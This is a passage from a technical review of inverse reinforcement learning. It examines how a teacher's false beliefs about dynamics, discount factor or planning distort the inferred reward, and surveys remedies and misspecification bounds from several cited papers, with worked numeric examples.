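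With limited data, even a learner whose hypotheses include the right explanation may reject it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work for the sake of a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, and a model with the right goal but small errors elsewhere can easily do worse. They suggest judging models by the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which here are those for day 100.

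Their other examples concern beliefs. If someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, a learner that assumes they knew will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Watching them take more pills would do little to distinguish these explanations. An observer would learn more by asking them, telling them that the drug doesn't work, or seeing what they do when the same pill has a different effect.

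The theorem applies to such evidence too, because answering a question is also behaviour. Each kind of evidence therefore needs its own assumption about how it relates to what the teacher believes or wants.

### Tasks with a known cost

If the learner knows the cost of a task, the teacher's behaviour constrains what the teacher's beliefs could be. Even so, the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe also needed restrictions on the form of those beliefs. One task is seldom enough. In the problem with 10 states and four actions, the beliefs have 360 free numbers and each task supplies 30, so the learner needs at least 12 tasks with different known costs, or a model of the beliefs with far fewer parameters.

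Reddy and colleagues' two-step method takes this approach, which assumes that the teacher pursues the stated cost and holds the same beliefs in new tasks. For example, a player who cares about style as well as the score will appear to hold odd beliefs about the game's physics. The learner also has to know how the teacher plans, or it will mistake a short planning horizon for false beliefs.

It does not always need to know the whole cost. Suppose the learner knows only that a fall costs 100, and then installs a net that reduces this to 3. The teacher's choices before and after give two equations:

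x + 100q = 34.3

x + 3q = 2

The equations give q = 1/3 and x = 1, the true values. This works if the teacher trusts the net and believes that it leaves the chance of a fall unchanged. If the teacher doesn't trust the net, it doesn't change their behaviour, so the right-hand side of the second equation is also 34.3 and the learner infers q = 0 and x = 34.3. The learner would then be certain that the teacher has no fear of falling and just dislikes the route.

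### Demonstrations under several dynamics

Changing the dynamics while keeping the cost the same can also provide the missing information. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call the ambiguity that remains in a given environment experimental unidentifiability. They proved that a learner who can place an optimal agent in any environment needs only a small number of environments to eliminate this ambiguity.

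For soft-optimal teachers, Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough. Each environment leaves a family of costs that fit, and the true cost belongs to both families. With a tilde marking the second environment, consider the equation

w(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action. Each side is a change to the cost that has no effect on behaviour in that environment. If the equation holds only when w or w̃ is constant, the two policies determine the cost up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition: identification fails if a harmless change in one environment can equal a harmless, non-trivial change in the other.

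With 10 states and four actions there are 40 equations for 20 unknowns, so sufficiently different environments should meet the condition. But if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the cost. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an exact condition for environments that differ only in the discount factor, and extend the analysis to three experts.

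A cost can transfer to new dynamics even if the learner has not fully identified it. Rawat and Rust report that Rolland and colleagues proved this for training environments with linearly independent transition matrices. Villin and colleagues describe a related guarantee from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024). It depends on the angle between the set of cost changes that leave behaviour unchanged in the old environment and the set that leave it unchanged in the new one. When the angle is small, the parts of the cost that the learner could not infer have little effect in the new environment.

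### Whether the teacher's beliefs change with the world

All these results rely on the matched-dynamics assumption holding in every environment. When the world changes, the teacher's model must change in the same way, or the learner must at least know how that model changes.

Suppose the short route has two versions, and the real chance of a fall is 0.1 on the first and 0.3 on the second. Walking either one costs 1, and a fall costs 100. The learner isn't given these two costs, but it is given the detour's cost of 5, so it can use the teacher's choice probabilities to calculate the total cost the teacher expects on each short route. It assumes that the teacher knows the real chances. The table shows what it infers from teachers with different beliefs about them.

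| Chances the teacher believes in | Expected total costs | Inferred cost of walking | Inferred cost of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 (correct) | 11 and 31 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 (too high by 0.2) | 31 and 51 | 21 | 100 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 (twice the real chance) | 21 and 61 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 (no difference noticed) | 21 and 21 | 21 | 0 |

In each row, exactly one pair of costs fits, and it fits perfectly. The second environment removes the ambiguity, but the inferred costs are correct only for the first teacher.

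The last row is an instance of a general result that follows from the theorem of Cao and colleagues. If the teacher's beliefs don't change between two environments, neither does their policy π. The trivial cost −log π(a|s) reproduces that policy under any dynamics. If the environments meet the condition above, it is the only cost that fits both, up to an added constant. The additional evidence therefore makes the learner wrongly certain that the teacher takes each habitual action for its own sake and doesn't care about later consequences.

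A third version of the route would provide a check. The teachers in the table would pass it, because each chance they believe is a fixed number plus a fixed multiple of the real one. But a teacher who ignores small risks and exaggerates large ones would generally fail, because no single pair of costs would fit all three routes. The learner would then know that something is wrong, but not whether the error lies in the beliefs or the planner.

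### Choosing the environments

Changing an environment can be much easier than collecting another demonstration. For example, a robotics laboratory can vary an object's mass or friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every recording. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose from a fixed set of dynamics. The learner first tries each one to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward where its estimate is most uncertain.

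They proved that after n rounds with m demonstrations each, the largest loss in any available environment is at most proportional to 1/(nm), up to logarithmic factors. This holds once the first phase has gathered enough information, provided m is not too large. The bound grows with the number of reward dimensions that the environments can reveal, but not with the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, a further error remains if good behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

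In one test, the learner could choose from 100 mazes of 49 squares, with three goals of different value. A version without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that took 100 when the mazes were used in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The soft-optimal expert moved at random there, which showed that the ordinary squares all had the same reward.

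The simulated experts in these tests knew every maze. An appendix on misspecified experts allows for an imperfect expert, but only if a single reward, close to the true one, explains the expert's behaviour in every available environment. This covers an expert who is slightly wrong about the goal or who chooses more randomly than the learner assumes. The extra error from such an expert remains however many demonstrations the learner sees.

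A false belief about the dynamics meets this requirement only if it is both regular and small. The second teacher's belief in the table is regular, since one cost fits both routes, but it is not small, since the inferred walking cost of 21 is far from 1. If a teacher ignores small risks and exaggerates large ones, their belief is not regular, so the guarantee would not apply.

### Asking what the teacher believes

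The most direct way to learn what a teacher believes is to ask. If the original teacher in the two-route example says that the chance of a fall is one in three, the equation x + 100q = 34.3 gives x as about 1. But the answer has to be precise. If the teacher says one in four, the learner infers x = 9.3 and again prefers the detour, at a cost of 5, to the short route.

Most measurements of belief are much cruder. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants in the driving study which skills the car should learn, and had the language model GPT-4 rate the safety sentiment of each answer from 1 to 10. Ratings were lower for people who had watched the car crash than for people who had watched it drive well. This indicates that the videos affected beliefs, but a learner can't convert such a rating into the probabilities in P_T.

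People may also act on beliefs other than the ones they report. In the trial with Elfie the elf, a learner that used the rated chance of slipping as P_T would have mistaken any belief the rating missed for a preference.

### Asking about what the teacher left out

A teacher may also fail to show a preference because they were attending to something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The model gives a trajectory τ the probability

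P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(τ) )

where φ_i is a feature, θ_i its weight in the reward, and β_i measures how consistently the person attends to it. Only the product β_iθ_i affects the probability. If it is zero, the person may be indifferent to the laptop (θ_i = 0) or may not have been paying attention to it (β_i = 0), and more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two.

The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, comparing each feature's variation with that in simulated trajectories generated by either pursuing or ignoring that feature. A language model provides a prior on which features are likely to matter. The robot then names the uncertain features, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it estimates the reward, it weights the old and new demonstrations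 according to which features the person was attending to.

Merker and colleagues recovered the reward significantly better with such questions than with random questions or passive data collection. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative corrections after an explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance.

The method assumes that the learner already has the relevant features and that people attend to whatever the robot names. A question might also suggest that the laptop matters more than the person thinks. Asking a question does not correct false beliefs, so someone who wrongly believes the laptop is waterproof can consider the question carefully and still move the cup right past the laptop.

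### Telling the teacher the facts

A learner can also try to correct the teacher's beliefs. If the teacher in the two-route example is told that the short route is safe and believes it, P_T becomes equal to P. The learner then correctly infers x = 1 from the teacher's new choices. Comparing the choices before and after the correction also reveals the old belief, because the expected cost falls by 33.3, which equals 100q.

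This works only if the information changes the belief completely and changes nothing else. Suppose the teacher is only partly convinced and now puts the chance of a fall at 0.1, so the expected cost of the short route is 11. A learner that assumes full conviction infers x = 11, still prefers the detour, and estimates the old belief as 0.23 instead of 0.33. A teacher who takes the short route only to please the experimenter causes the opposite error.

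Some of a teacher's false beliefs are about the learner. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), a person teaches a simulated learner a card-sorting task. By default, the learner gives the feedback that will gain it the most information. If the person's teaching suggests that they are wrong about what the learner already knows, the learner also states what it knows about the relevant feature. To detect the mistake, however, the learner needs a model of how people choose what to teach, which is another assumption about the planner.

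Dandekar and colleagues study beliefs about what an agent will be able to do after training. A person might prefer a clip of a car driving along a cliff edge because they expect the car to drive perfectly. If the trained car is less capable, learning from that preference could send it over the edge. The most useful belief is therefore an accurate estimate of what training can achieve.

They tested this with simulated people on a grid with two cliffs. Some of the agents took random steps that no training could remove. When half of an agent's choices were random, training on preferences from people who knew this gave an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for people who expected no randomness. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. At the fourth, 10 per cent randomness, the agent did better when people expected none (3.11 against 1.47).

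Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about known limitations, such as a car's unusually limited turning radius, or showing them the agent's current behaviour at intervals during training. The human study supports this only in part, because it showed that a video can shift preferences but not that the preferences became more accurate. Videos could also manipulate people, for instance by hiding the agent's failures, so Dandekar and colleagues advise choosing clips that represent its real behaviour.

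Correcting a teacher also assumes that the learner's own model is right. A robot that has crossed a path only in summer may have good evidence that nobody slips there. If it persuades a teacher who has seen the path in winter that nobody slips there, it replaces a correct belief with a false one, and the teacher's later demonstrations will no longer reflect the risk of slipping.

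## How much an error in the assumed teacher distorts the cost

More evidence can make the learner's model of the teacher more accurate, but no researcher will ever have an exact model of a person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses the practical question of how much error a researcher has to remove before the inferred cost becomes accurate.

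An inaccurate account of the teacher can make the inferred cost differ from the true cost. A learner that plans with the inferred cost can then choose badly in the environment of the demonstrations or after the dynamics change. These three errors can differ greatly in size. In the two-route example, the learner overestimated the cost of the short route by 33.3 but lost only 4 by taking the detour on the original map.

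### When only exact agreement counts

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions, each of which turns a reward into a policy. The learner assumes the function f, but the teacher really follows g. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R), where R is the true reward, and settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). They call f robust to g if four conditions hold:

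- whenever f(R′) = g(R), the rewards R′ and R are equivalent
- whenever f(R′) = f(R), they are equivalent too, so the learner would succeed with a teacher who really followed f
- f can produce every policy that g produces
- f and g are not the same function

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Both definitions concern behaviour under one environment's fixed dynamics, not the reward values themselves.

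Skalse and Abate call a noisy teacher Boltzmann-rational only if they compare actions as if they would choose optimally from the next step onward. A soft-optimal teacher instead allows for their own later randomness. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational teacher still finds the right optimal policies if the real teacher takes every action some of the time and, in each state, takes the best actions most often. But a learner that assumes either kind of noisy teacher gets the full ranking of policies right only if the real teacher differs from the assumed one in temperature alone. A learner that assumes a strictly optimal teacher tolerates no error in that assumption.

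The margin also disappears when the teacher plans with different dynamics. Skalse and Abate proved that f is then not robust to g, even if the dynamics differ only for one action in one state, and even if only the optimal policies have to match. The proof assumes that each function gives the same output after any reward change that leaves every action's expected reward the same under that function's dynamics, which is true of nearly all sensible models. A similar theorem covers a wrong discount factor, unless actions don't affect the next state.

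These theorems don't distinguish between a slightly wrong reward and a completely wrong one. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct dynamics would give similar optimal policies, but they left the question to further work.

### A distance between rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced equivalence with a distance. The ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of reward values is a poor choice. Multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it a long way without changing any preference, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. They used a measure called the STARC distance, which takes three steps to compute:

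1. For each reward, find the smallest reward that differs from it only in ways that affect no comparison between policies.
2. Divide the result by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. When there are many states and actions, two rewards picked at random are usually about 0.7 apart. The distance also limits the harm from using the wrong reward. If a learner switches to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high, the loss in true reward is at most

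U × (distance) × (true return of the best policy − true return of the worst)

where U is a constant for the environment. So although the STARC distance compares rewards, it measures behaviour under one stated set of dynamics.

The 2024 paper shows that the earlier expectation fails in the worst case. No matter how closely the learner's assumed dynamics or discount factor match those the teacher plans with, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. A wrong temperature does no harm because it only rescales the reward.

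A grid example illustrates the proof. Suppose moves never slip and the learner knows this, but the teacher believes that 1 per cent of moves slip diagonally, equally often to either side. The table gives two possible rewards for a step.

| Where the step goes | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 199 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −199 |
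| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

Under reward B, the teacher expects the command "right" to earn 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1, the same as under reward A. The other commands also have the same expected values under both rewards, so a teacher who wants A and a teacher who wants B behave identically, and the learner infers the same reward from each.

On firm ground, where nobody slips, A and B are exact opposites, at a distance of 1, so any cost the learner infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. A more accurate teacher doesn't help, because if the believed chance of a slip falls to 0.1 per cent, replacing 199 with 1,999 brings the problem back. Skalse and Abate give a similar example in which the three possible directions are equally likely.

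Assuming the wrong discount factor can distort the inferred cost, because changes that cancel out under one discount factor may not cancel out under another. For example, if a route has two stages, we can subtract 90 from the cost of the first and add 100 to the cost of the second. For a teacher with a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted cost of the route stays the same, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. With a discount factor of 0.95, it rises by 5. If both changes are a hundred times larger, it rises by 500.

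The right restriction on the possible rewards can remove such pairs. Reward B depends on where a step lands, so a learner that considers only costs of the form c(s,a) excludes it. But Skalse and Abate pointed out in 2023 that such a cost can still change by a term that the teacher incurs on entering a state and recovers on leaving it. The dynamics determine which of these changes are harmless. So in most environments, some changes that don't affect a teacher who plans with P_T do alter the ranking of policies under P. A much stronger restriction, to rewards that are non-zero for only one transition, does make the discount factor irrelevant to the optimal policy.

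Another theorem in the 2024 paper shows that small differences in behaviour, whatever their cause, can correspond to opposite rewards if the policy depends continuously on the reward, as it does for a soft-optimal teacher. The simplest example is a teacher with very weak preferences, who acts almost at random. Excluding very small rewards does not solve this, because adding a large term that affects no preference makes a small reward look large. A learner with a finite record of behaviour can only estimate the teacher's policy, so it faces this problem even with a perfect model of how the teacher plans.

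### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the error in the reward directly, as the squared distance ‖θ′ − θ‖² between the true reward parameters θ and the learner's maximum-likelihood estimate θ′. They measured the error in the assumed teacher by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. To set aside identifiability, they assumed that a learner with the correct model of the teacher would find θ.

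Their first theorem shows that, for any dataset with continuous actions, there is a teacher whose choice probabilities are as close as desired to the assumed ones in every state, but for whom the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. The proof puts a very narrow interval around each recorded action and makes the teacher more likely to act within those intervals, but only if θ has its true value. This barely affects the divergence because the intervals are narrow, but it changes the likelihood of the data because every recorded action lies inside one.

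In one example, actions range from 0 to 1 and a larger θ favours larger actions. The record contains a single action, 1, so the learner infers a θ near 1. The true θ is near 0, but the teacher greatly overvalues actions within a tiny distance of 1. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the teacher's bias has to coincide with the exact actions in the record. The intervals of overvalued actions also have to shrink as the dataset grows.

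Their positive theorem also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, must curve downward by at least some constant κ. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it must not become more likely again. Even simple problems can violate this condition. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

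Let D be the divergence at the true θ, averaged over the states that the teacher visits. Under the condition, the expected squared error satisfies

‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/κ) D

With unlimited data, the proof is short. The average log-likelihood peaks at θ′, and since it curves downward by at least κ, it is lower at θ by at least (κ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖². But at θ the assumed model falls short of a perfect fit by exactly D, and no parameter can do better than a perfect fit. The drop from θ′ to θ is therefore at most D. (The published proof drops a term that is not always positive, but this argument avoids that step.)

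The bound on the squared error in θ is proportional to D, so the bound on the error itself is proportional to √D. Reducing D by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the error by a factor of 10.

The constant κ can also be very small. If θ, the difference in cost between two roads, is 4.6, a soft-optimal teacher takes the better road on 99 per cent of trips. If the teacher is slightly more careful and takes it on 99.9 per cent of trips, the estimate rises to 6.9. A change of the same size in probability, from 50 to 50.9 per cent, moves the estimate by less than 0.04. When a teacher almost never takes the worse road, the likelihood is nearly flat, and a small error in the assumed teacher produces a large error in the cost.

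For a teacher with a false belief about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues derived the further bound

D ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward in absolute size, and Δ is the largest total difference between the teacher's next-state probabilities and the assumed ones. A wrong discount factor gives a similar formula, with the difference between the two discount factors in place of Δ. In their own grid worlds, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound on D is 75,000Δ. The squared error there could not exceed 4 in any case, so the experiments are much more informative than the formula.

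### Tests with simulated and human teachers

The experiments used 8 by 4 grid worlds in three layouts. The teacher could head for a distant goal worth θ = 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and 30 per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner chose among 64 values of θ from 1 to 4. Some simulated teachers underestimated the chance of an unintended move, and others discounted the future too steeply. In both cases, Hong and colleagues found that small divergences in behaviour went with small errors in θ. In one layout the same false belief caused a larger error than in the others, and it also changed the teacher's behaviour more. The divergence in behaviour was therefore a better guide to the error than the size of the false belief.

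They found the same pattern in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where θ was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly a unit of power would push the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The researchers made each estimate from 10,000 recorded observations and repeated it with ten samples.

The researchers recorded 10 people playing a version with discrete controls and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of assumed teachers, each a mixture of a near-optimal policy and the imitation policy. The more weight a mixture gave to the imitation policy, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position.

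This result is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. First, the better mixtures contained more of the policy that the learner had to explain, whereas a researcher who refines a model of human planning has no guarantee of getting closer to how people actually plan. Second, θ was a single number in every experiment, so the learner had no other parameters that could have adjusted to compensate for a wrong assumption about the teacher.

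### Why both results can be true

The formula for the cost residual helps to reconcile the two sides. If the cost has the form c(s,a) and Δ is again the largest total difference in next-state probabilities, the size of the residual is at most

(γ/2) × Δ × (largest J_T − smallest J_T)

A belief that is wrong by one percentage point has Δ = 0.02. With γ = 0.9 and a spread of 10 between the best and worst cost-to-go, the residual is at most 0.09. All other costs that fit the behaviour rank policies the same way under P, so a learner that plans with any of them in the original environment incurs a true cost at most 2 × 0.09/(1 − γ) = 1.8 above the lowest possible.

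So a small false belief does limited harm under the same dynamics if the teacher believes the stakes are moderate. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows stakes of any size. In the grid example, the teacher believes that a slip is rare but worth 199, while a step on firm ground is worth only 1 or −1.

How large the error looks also depends on how it is measured. If every value of reward B is divided by 199, so that no reward is larger than 1, the teacher is almost indifferent, and the learner infers that a step to the right earns about 0.005 when it really loses 0.005. A squared distance like the one Hong and colleagues use would be tiny, but the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards on firm ground would still be 1, because it ignores scale. The learner loses only about 0.01 per step compared with the best policy, but that is the largest loss possible on firm ground.

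The two sides also make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. A single bad case, however improbable, is enough to break one of Skalse and Abate's guarantees. They acknowledge this and suggest limiting the analysis to likely rewards, though the true reward then has to be among them. Strong log-concavity excludes such cases from the start, because if two values of θ produce the same behaviour, the likelihood cannot have a single peak and κ cannot be positive. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate the assumption of a unique best reward, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds.

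The optimistic theorem is therefore most useful to an engineer who knows the relevant features and needs to estimate a few weights. It provides no guarantee for a learner with a flexible cost function, such as a neural network that can assign a separate value to every state and action.

Neither Hong and colleagues nor Skalse and Abate offer a general guarantee for new dynamics. Hong and colleagues bounded the error in the reward parameters θ instead of the learner's performance, because small errors in the reward can greatly reduce performance in some test environments. Skalse and Abate showed that the standard models, even when they describe the teacher correctly, cannot guarantee the right optimal policies after a change in the dynamics or the discount factor, though a change in the starting state does not cause this problem.

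### An expert in a different environment

A learner may also have to act under different dynamics from the expert, for example when it drives a car that handles differently from the one in the demonstrations. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. The mismatch is between two real environments, and the expert has no false beliefs and plans correctly for its own.

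Their learner knows its own dynamics but not the expert's. It sees how often the expert visits each state and looks for a policy that visits the states equally often in its own environment. It ignores the expert's actions, because the right action in one environment may be wrong in the other. Let d be the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities of the two environments. Compared with a learner whose expert had demonstrated in the learner's own environment, the loss in true reward is at most

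γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

This bound applies to behaviour, not to the inferred reward. If R_max is 1 and the environments differ by one percentage point (d = 0.02), the bound is 1.8 for γ = 0.9 and 198 for γ = 0.99, where the worst possible loss is 200.

A small example shows how the loss arises. In the learner's environment, one action leads to a good state worth 1 per step. In the expert's environment, the same action fails 10 per cent of the time and leads to a bad state worth −1 per step. A second action always leads to the bad state. The expert never chooses the second action but ends up in the bad state on one run in ten. To match how often the expert reaches each state, the learner deliberately takes the second action 10 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, its loss is 1.8.

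This example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to d. Viano and colleagues cite it as evidence that the bound is tight, but here d is 0.2 and the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss.

Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent. At each step, the opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and chooses the worst action for the learner. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the learner and the opponent together match the expert's state frequencies, then keeps only the learner's policy. In the example, an opponent that takes control 10 per cent of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner can always take the good action and its loss falls to zero. In general, however, the proven bound for the robust algorithm is looser than for the ordinary algorithm, because it includes an extra term proportional to 1 − α.

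The tests used four grid worlds and a fifth in which coloured objects determined the reward. The researchers replaced up to 20 per cent of the expert's transitions and up to 10 per cent of the learner's with random jumps. As the mismatch grew, the ordinary method did steadily worse, while the robust method performed nearly as well as a planner that knew the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method was too cautious and sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one. It needs a suitable α, and the main comparison used the best of four values. If the opponent is too weak, the robust method declines with the mismatch much as the ordinary one does. The robust method also did better in a grid world with continuous states and actions.

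In Viano and colleagues' setting, the same dynamics govern the expert's plans and the recorded outcomes. This is not true of a teacher with a false belief about the dynamics. If such a teacher demonstrates in the learner's own environment, d is zero, but a learner that matches the teacher's state frequencies still reproduces the results of the teacher's mistakes.

One of their lemmas does apply to false beliefs, because it compares only the policies that result from planning. If two soft-optimal planners have the same reward but different dynamics, the total difference in their choice probabilities in any state is at most a constant times the difference in dynamics. A small enough false belief therefore hardly changes what the teacher does, so it is also hard to detect from the teacher's actions.
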